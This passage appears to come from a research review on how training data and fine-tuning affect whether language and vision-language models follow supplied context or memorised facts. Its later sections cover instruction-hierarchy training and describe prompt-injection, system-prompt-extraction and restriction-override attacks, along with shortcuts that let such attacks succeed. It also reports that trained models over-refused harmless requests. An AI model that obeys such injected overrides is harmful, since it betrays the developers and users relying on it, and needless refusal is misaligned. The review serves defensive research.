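Kim and colleagues also compared the two base models with versions fine-tuned on Tulu, a collection of instructions and example answers.

| Model | Memory before (%) | Memory after (%) | Context before (%) | Context after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8 | 18.3 | 5.3 | 77.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1 | 21.4 | 38.9 | 71.6 |

Both models reversed their preference. The rates at which they gave memorised answers differed by almost 32 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 3 points afterwards, so the shared fine-tuning data nearly removed a difference left by pretraining. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to examples that reward answers based on the supplied text. The models also learn a new format and many new tasks from Tulu, and this comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the examples.

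One experiment isolated a possible cause by fine-tuning the biography models on 1,000 people for 500 steps, after 16,000 steps of pretraining. A model pretrained with 1% errors relied on memory less after fine-tuning on error-free documents. A model pretrained without errors relied on memory more after fine-tuning on documents with errors, especially for facts it had learned well, and higher error rates had a larger effect. A small fine-tuning set can therefore change how much a model relies on context if the context in that set is more or less reliable than in pretraining.

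### Sources that agree with the majority

Models can also learn to favor facts from certain kinds of document. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. One version of a person's life might be written like a newspaper article and another like a novel. They then checked which version's facts the model assigned a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference.

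The newspaper version won 63.9% of comparisons with the novel and 60.7% of those with social media posts. Correctly spelled biographies won 59.5% of comparisons with misspelled ones. Results varied widely by type of fact, with newspapers beating novels 80.1% of the time on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers. The preference for newspapers remained when the test sentences imitated a novel, so a match in style between the test and training text doesn't fully explain it. In Pythia, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

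Li and colleagues proposed that models favour styles whose claims usually agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, whose biographies of the same people contradicted each other. For some people, they added ten biographies without a named source. When nine of these supported A and one supported B, the trained model also favoured A's claims about the remaining people, for whom the data contained only one biography from each group. When five supported each side, the model had almost no preference.

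The same method changed preferences the model already had. Its preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the two had equal support and reversed when novels had nine times as much support as newspapers.

In these experiments, the sources conflict in the training data rather than in the prompt, so the preference determines which claim the model memorises. It may not determine which of two documents the model follows when answering a question. The researchers also tested only fine-tuning, because the same experiment in pretraining would have cost too much. Kim and colleagues' work with errors is a partial test in pretraining. In their work, a false value in the leading paragraph contradicted everything else in the corpus about that person, and the model learned to trust such paragraphs less.

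### Does a surplus of text cause text bias?

For vision-language models, the leading explanation based on data is the one that Deng and colleagues proposed for "blind faith in text". Suppose that a model learns from N text-only examples and M multimodal ones. The derivation gives upper limits on its average loss, or prediction error, on new examples of each kind. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are:

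multimodal loss ≤ lowest possible multimodal loss + N/(N + M) × gap + sampling error

text loss ≤ lowest possible text loss + M/(N + M) × gap + sampling error

The gap is the largest difference that any permitted setting of the weights could produce between the average loss on text and the average loss on multimodal data. Training minimises the average loss over all N + M examples. If most of them are text, this average is close to the text loss and may be a poor guide to the multimodal loss. With nine text examples for every multimodal one, the limit for multimodal data includes 90% of the gap, while the limit for text includes only 10%. Deng and colleagues conclude that models may favour text because they learn it better.

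The derivation assumes that examples of each kind are independent samples from a fixed distribution, that each input has one correct output, and that training finds the weights with the lowest total loss on both kinds together. It also limits the size of the weights and how sharply the loss and the activation function can change. Joint training is the least realistic of these assumptions, since most open vision-language models learn from text alone first and from images later.

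Even if all the assumptions hold, the conclusion doesn't follow from the formulas. They give upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit does not guarantee a higher loss. They also compare text-only examples with multimodal examples, whereas a source conflict sets text against an image within one multimodal example, so the derivation doesn't show which of the two the model would follow.

A model can have a low multimodal loss while making little use of the image. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) tested models without a separate image encoder and measured how much the real image lowered the loss compared with a blank one. After 40 billion training tokens, the reduction was 30% to 46% for charts but only 3% for screenshots of software. The models predicted most of the remaining text from the words before it. With a pretrained encoder, the reduction for the same kind of screenshots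 was 52%, so the images contained useful information.

### Experiments that vary the mixture

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a 1.7-billion-parameter language backbone from scratch on four data mixtures, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives average scores on 16 visual question-answering tests, taken after instruction tuning, and on 12 language tests.

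| Text-only to image–text data | Visual questions (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 28.0 (blank images) | 50.1 |
| 90:10 | 41.2 | 49.3 |
| 70:30 | 43.4 | 48.0 |
| 50:50 | 43.0 | 47.7 |

Raising the image–text share from 10% to 30% helped with visual questions, but raising it further to 50% did not. The model that never saw an image still scored 28.0%, which shows how much a model can achieve from the wording of the questions.

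Timing had a larger effect than these changes in the ratio. In another comparison, four models each received 10% image–text data overall, but three began with text alone. The model that received images from the start scored 42.5% on visual questions. Those that first received them a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through training scored between 34.4% and 35.1%. N and M were in the same proportion for all four, so the ratio in Deng and colleagues' formula cannot explain the drop.

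*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also found that models came to rely on language patterns when images were introduced late, and called this "vision laziness". In a separate experiment, it kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and added text until text made up 80% of the total. Visual understanding improved at every step, so extra text can help a model understand images, at least when it does not replace visual data.

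Neither study tested how the models resolve conflicts. No published experiment appears to have varied the ratio of text to multimodal data in pretraining and then measured which source the finished model follows. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments in which Deng and colleagues varied the share of text-only examples while keeping the total number of examples constant. Without any text-only examples, LLaVA-NeXT-7B could become too cautious and reject helpful texts along with false ones. This fits the idea that text-only data increases trust in text. But more examples with images, including some with false texts, replaced the text-only ones, and they may have made the model more cautious. When the researchers used more fine-tuning data, the model's reliance on false texts fell from 58% to 25%, while its reliance on accurate ones stayed fairly steady.

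MC² also used fine-tuning to find that a larger proportion of conflict examples shifts a model's preference further. An older study, *TraVLR* (2021), mixed caption-only and image-only examples into training data that otherwise paired the two. This reduced text bias somewhat, though the comparison used only one seed.

The models Brown and colleagues trained would suit a direct test, because they share an architecture and differ in the training mixture or in when images were introduced. The models that saw images late answer visual questions less accurately, so if they followed false captions more often, that would not be enough to show that their integration weights differ.

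## One base model, several fine-tunings

Only post-training can explain a difference between two models fine-tuned from the same base, and that difference can be large. Fouilhé and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained versions the same false statements about capitals and other facts. The Instruct versions of Ministral 3 gave the memorised answer 20.9 percentage points more often than their base models, and the Reasoning versions gave it 5.0 points less often. Post-training lowered Qwen3's rate by 12.7 points. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of fact, averaged over model sizes.

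| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral 3 Instruct | Ministral 3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |

On capitals, the Instruct and Reasoning versions of Ministral differed most at the smallest size. For the tenth of countries mentioned most often, the 3-billion-parameter base model gave the memorised capital 39.1% of the time, its Instruct version 96.3% and its Reasoning version 13.5%. Across all countries, the gap between Instruct and Reasoning was 78 points at 3 billion parameters, 58 at 8 billion and 29 at 14 billion.

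Some reversals don't show up in the averages. On questions about book authors, Qwen3's post-training cut memorised answers by 59.8 points at 8 billion parameters but raised them by 7.2 at 14 billion. Only the Instruct versions changed consistently, giving more memorised answers in 17 of 18 combinations of model size and kind of fact. Their three sizes have related base models, so they don't confirm the pattern independently.

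Post-training can lower a model's rate of memorised answers without making it rely more on context. It lowered Qwen3-0.6B's rate of memorised answers by an average of 12.2 points, but the model's rate of in-context answers also fell, from 89% to 76%, and it gave more answers that matched neither source. The Ministral Instruct models do seem more resistant to context. When a coherent passage replaced the single false sentence, the base and Reasoning models followed it 97% of the time at every size, while the Instruct models followed it only 71% to 76% of the time.

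The comparison does not show which part of post-training caused the shifts. The example answers, preference pairs and rewards could all contribute, and so could chance, because each version at each size is a single released model. The prompt format may matter too, because the post-trained models were used without their chat templates. Changes in wording shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers by up to 95 points, compared with up to 71.5 for its base model. Some of the apparent change in trust may therefore be a change in how the model responds to wording.

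### Reliance on context rises and then falls

A comparison of finished models also misses what happens during fine-tuning. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B repeatedly while fine-tuning them on three instruction data sets, Tulu, UltraChat and Alpaca. They used three kinds of conflict:

- biographies of 500 real people with some details replaced
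- 400 questions about passages describing invented world events
- famous quotations that the model had to finish with the wrong word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy"

In every combination of model and data set, reliance on context rose and then fell. For Llama2-7B on Tulu, the average share of answers that followed the context rose from 30% to about 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading comprehension kept improving long after the decline began. On the quotations, the peak came well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Telling the model to prioritise the context did not prevent the decline.

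Goyal and colleagues then removed possible causes from the training data, mostly using Llama2-7B and Alpaca. They first dropped the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals, in case the model was memorising facts that the test contradicted. Reliance on context still fell in a test about capitals. It also fell when they trained only on the roughly 30% of examples that came with a context, and when they trained on SQuAD, a reading data set in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

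Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context nearly stopped the decline. Goyal and colleagues call the remaining examples context-critical. "Emmy loved playing the violin" is context-critical for a question about Emmy's instrument, because the model has no other information about Emmy. The same sentence about Einstein is not, because the model may be able to answer from its earlier training. Such a passage can teach the model little about using passages, even if it is accurate and relevant.

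### Why the gradient changes direction

To explain the timing, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input is a context word, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The score of an answer is a weighted sum:

answer score = context attention × context support + subject attention × subject support + relation attention × relation support

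Support is how strongly a word favours the answer once the head attends to it. The subject's support comes from facts the model memorised in pretraining. Fine-tuning can change the attention, and the examples the model still gets wrong change it most. If the model gives the right answer probability p, training on that example pushes the answer's score up in proportion to 1 − p.

Suppose the model trains on two examples, one in which Emmy plays the cello and one in which Einstein plays the violin. For Emmy, the correct answer gets support of 8 from the context and 0 from the subject. For Einstein, it gets 3 from the context and 6 from the subject. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the relation gets no attention and that there are nine wrong answers, each with a score of zero.

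If the context gets 0.2 of the attention and the subject gets 0.8, the scores are 1.6 for Emmy's cello and 5.4 for Einstein's violin, which give probabilities of 0.35 and 0.96. Moving attention from context to subject changes each example's log-probability at a rate of (1 − p) × (subject support − context support), which is about −5.2 for Emmy and +0.1 for Einstein. Emmy's example has the larger effect, so training moves attention towards the context.

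Once the context has 0.9 of the attention, the probabilities are 0.99 for Emmy and 0.75 for Einstein. The rates are now about −0.05 and +0.75, so Einstein's example outweighs Emmy's and training moves attention back towards the subject. When the model is later given a false context about a famous person, the extra attention to the subject makes the memorised answer more likely.

The proof covers only the first two training steps of this simplified network, and it requires at least as many context-critical examples as other examples. It also keeps fixed the weights that determine each word's support. When those weights can change, the model can memorise the answers to context-critical examples, after which those examples no longer teach it to use the context. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca, as the analysis predicts, but Goyal and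 colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in answers.

Their remedies only partly worked. Adding passages with replaced names, equal to 10% of Alpaca, improved context-following on the biographies, which resemble those passages, but not on the quotations. It also cut accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Training only the attention weights helped on the invented events but not on the other two sets, and it could lower scores on standard tests. Filtering the data also lowered those scores.

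Inversion could make siblings diverge if two developers trained the same base model on the same data but stopped at different points on the curve. It does not fully explain why the Ministral Instruct models rely on memory more than their base models do, because Llama2-7B's reliance on context ended slightly above where it started. Released models have often also gone through preference training or reinforcement learning, and Goyal and colleagues studied only instruction tuning.

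The mechanism also suggests that one data set could affect two base models differently, because whether an example is context-critical depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A larger base model could probably answer more of the same examples from memory, so fine-tuning might shift it further back towards relying on memory.

### A bias between chat roles

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding information in its context when nothing contradicts that information. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* with a "needle in a haystack" test, where a model has to repeat a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. They compared eight open base models, from five families, with their official instruction-tuned versions. Most of the tuned versions made more errors than their base models. Removing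 the chat template from the prompt reduced the errors, in some cases to below the base model's level.

The tuned models had therefore kept the ability to find the sentence, but used it less when markers labelled the text as a user's message. In every model tested, adding the markers reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the start of the model's own reply. Wang, Bai and colleagues then manually raised the attention to the user's text in the two Llama-2 chat models. This recovered some of the loss, with the larger model's recall rising from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the markers. However, it slightly lowered scores on a test that required arithmetic with numbers from a passage.

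They also tried to prevent the bias during training by adding a special token to instructions whose answers depended on the context. They found these instructions by measuring how much attention a small fine-tuned model gave to the user's text while producing each answer. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM passed their threshold. With the token present at test time, accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of model and data set, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT went from 34% to 70% on the needle test, but its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

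In Goyal and colleagues' account, training shifts the model towards relying on memory, while in the other explanation the model behaves differently when the role markers are present. Both explanations attribute the problem to training examples that the model can answer without reading the context, so they can be combined. Such examples may teach a model to give the user's text less attention, and the role markers may become one of the cues that trigger this habit.

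The role markers cannot explain everything, because Fouilhé and colleagues found large shifts between base and post-trained models without using any markers. The needle test also doesn't measure how a model handles a conflict, since the model has no memorised answer to the question. A failure there suggests that the model got weak evidence from the context, not that it gave the context little weight. Goyal and colleagues applied the template throughout. Running their conflicts at several points in training, with and without the template, would show how much of the later decline depends on the markers.

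### Training a priority order

When a developer's instructions conflict with a user's, the model has to judge authority rather than accuracy, which takes a different kind of training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from web pages and tools.

In training examples with compatible instructions, a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" was split across different messages, and the model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the user's text contains a command to output a greeting. The correct answer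 lists the verbs in that command.

The comparison model was a sibling with similar fine-tuning but no hierarchy examples. The trained model did better on all the main tests, by up to 63% on attempts to make it reveal its system message. It also resisted kinds of attack missing from its training data, and it far outperformed a model that only had the ranking explained in its system message. Its main drawback was that it more often refused harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like attacks.

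*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* used reinforcement learning instead. Its data set, VerIH, has 7,192 pairs of system and user messages, and in half of them Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to contradict the system message. In one pair, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the user asks for a meal plan without special formatting. The model reasons in writing about how the two messages relate, then answers. A program checks whether the answer obeys the system message, and the result determines the reward. The table gives scores on conflicts from a separate benchmark, IHEval. The hint is an instruction to reason about the two messages and put the system message first.

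| Model | No reasoning (%) | Reasoning (%) | Reasoning with hint (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

Reasoning and the hint raised the newest and largest model's score by 48 points, and training added only 1.5. That model could already rank the messages when told to. The smaller models gained 17 to 23 points from training.

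Some of the gain came from general practice at following instructions. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on compatible messages scored 54.0%, so about 8 of the 17 points gained did not require conflicts in the training data. Training without written reasoning gave 45.3%, and random rewards gave 41.1%. Although VerIH contains only single-turn conversations, training on it also raised Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts in multi-turn conversations from 40.6% to 84.5%.

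On the conflicts themselves, supervised fine-tuning on worked answers from gpt-oss-120b worked about as well as reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-8B scoring 62% to 66%. But when the fine-tuning updated all the weights, the model's score on a mathematics test fell to between 76% and 79%, compared with 94% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also had drawbacks. The written reasoning uses extra tokens, and on one test of planted instructions, the success rate of attacks on Phi-4-mini-reasoning rose from 39.5% to 57.9%.

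More recent work adds levels to the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and trains with a loss that accounts for how serious each violation is.

### Roles or shortcuts

A model can pass tests of instruction priority without learning what the roles mean. In Wallace and colleagues' scheme, hostile instructions appear only in lower-ranking text, so a model could learn to refuse anything that sounds like an override, whoever wrote it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, using a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on data built the same way. They used a system message instructing the model to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence instructing it to ignore that restriction.

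The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% of the time when it was in the system message, where the developer would have the authority to lift the restriction. The original model refused 100% of the time with the sentence in the user message and 74% of the time with it in the system message, so the model was less sensitive to the role after fine-tuning. The test used only 50 prompts and a reconstruction of OpenAI's data, and it does not show that OpenAI's own model behaves this way.

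Wang, Jiang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples and tested it on attacks. The training examples were harmless so that the model could not learn to succeed by recognising hostile phrasing. In each example, the system message set a task, such as classifying a question as factual or hypothetical, and the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a new request. Training raised the model's success rate against four sets of attacks from 0–10% to 33–90%.

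The model had partly learned to identify the system message by the kind of task in it. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its replies hardly changed. If it had learned the roles, it would have followed whichever task was now in the system message. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised success rates to between 72% and 96%.

The improved model still used another shortcut, treating whatever stood nearest the beginning of the text as the instruction to obey. In a simple password test, putting general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the real instruction cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Adding empty tokens or changing only the position numbers that the network receives had a similar effect, so the meaning of the added sentences was not responsible. This shortcut could also partly explain why Laddha and colleagues found an advantage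 for the first of two instructions in the same message, though they tested other models.

Both shortcuts give the right answer on training data and fail when the format changes, much like the bracket networks' reliance on the first symbol. Two siblings could therefore have the same system compliance on a benchmark but differ sharply once a developer adds a paragraph of background. VerIH may allow a similar shortcut, because its system messages contain formatting rules and its user messages contain tasks. The gains on longer conversations are evidence against such a narrow shortcut, but putting the tasks in the system messages and the formatting rules in the user messages would be a more direct test.

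### Building priority into the input

A chat template separates the system and user messages with only a few markers. To make the roles easier to tell apart, Wang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the two messages. On the original training data, this raised Llama's success rate against one set of attacks from 33% to 62% and against another from 33% to 37%, but lowered it against a third from 90% to 85%. Accuracy on ordinary passwords changed by no more than two points.

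Wallace and colleagues had suggested a more direct method, special embeddings for each level of the hierarchy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, built one. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and their method adds a second learned list that depends on the token's source:

input = token embedding + segment embedding

Four segment embeddings identify system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output, so every token is marked with its role, however long the message is. In Llama-3-8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, this adds only 16,384 parameters to about 8 billion.

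Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on the same data with and without the extra embeddings, so this is one of the few comparisons here that changes only the architecture. After training on ordinary examples, Llama-2-13B ignored instructions planted in outside data 66.4% of the time with the embeddings and 50.8% without them. When the training data included hostile examples, both versions resisted familiar attacks well, and the embeddings helped more against unfamiliar ones, raising the rate from 80.5% to 90.3%. General ability changed little.

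That experiment put system and user text in the same segment, so it separated instructions from data but not developers from users. When Llama-3-8B was trained with separate segments, its average resistance to several kinds of attack rose by up to 18.7 points. The embeddings made one version about 10 points more willing to answer harmless requests and two others slightly less willing. All the tests used single-turn conversations and models of 8 or 13 billion parameters. Most of them involved attacks, so it is unclear whether the embeddings help with an ordinary disagreement over format, or whether the models still use shortcuts like those Wang, Jiang and colleagues found.

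### Learning to answer without the image

In vision-language models, fine-tuning can teach a model to predict good answers without looking at the picture. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measured this in LLaVA-1.5-7B by splitting the effect of visual instruction tuning, the stage in which the model learns to answer questions about images. They tracked two quantities for the responses in the training data:

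gain with image = ln [ P after(response given instruction and image) / P before(response given instruction and image) ]

gain without image = ln [ P after(response given instruction) / P before(response given instruction) ]

The paper calls the second quantity language bias. During instruction tuning, it rose almost identically to the first. During preference training on 5,700 pairs of better and worse responses, the gain for the better responses was larger without the image than with it.

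Chen and Li conclude that instruction tuning and preference training both make the model rely too much on text, but their measurements support this more clearly for preference training. Suppose instruction tuning raises the probability of a response from 0.10 to 0.40 with the image and from 0.05 to 0.20 without it. Both log-probability gains are ln 4, or about 1.39. The image's contribution has not changed, because it doubles the probability both before and after training. Its contribution shrinks only if the gain is larger without the image, as it was in preference training. Some of the text-only gain is also harmless, because these models mostly produce short descriptive phrases before instruction tuning, and learning to write full answers makes the training responses more probable with or without an image.

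To limit the bias, Chen and Li added a penalty to the training loss for changes in the text-only probability. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised accuracy on questions from blind users from 50.1% to 54.0% and on science questions from 66.8% to 69.4%, but slightly lowered accuracy on real-world scenes, from 55.4% to 54.9%. On one benchmark, the rate of invented details was 54% after preference training without the penalty and 43% with a stronger version of it. Human judges found fewer errors in descriptions of 100 photographs after either remedy. Ordinary preference training reduced mentions of absent objects but increased most other kinds of error.

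None of these tests put a false caption beside an image. The text-only probability depends only on the instruction, so it corresponds most closely to the prior in Barua and colleagues' additive rule, not to the weight on a caption. A model could have a strong prior and still give captions little weight.

Language bias might still help explain why InstructBLIP leaned towards images in Hua and colleagues' tests, while LLaVA-1.5 sometimes followed captions. InstructBLIP's language model did not change during instruction tuning, so its text-only gain at that stage must have been zero. But the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that language bias was the cause. A better test would give conflicting captions to LLaVA-1.5 trained with and without Chen and Li's penalty, because those two versions differ only in the training loss.
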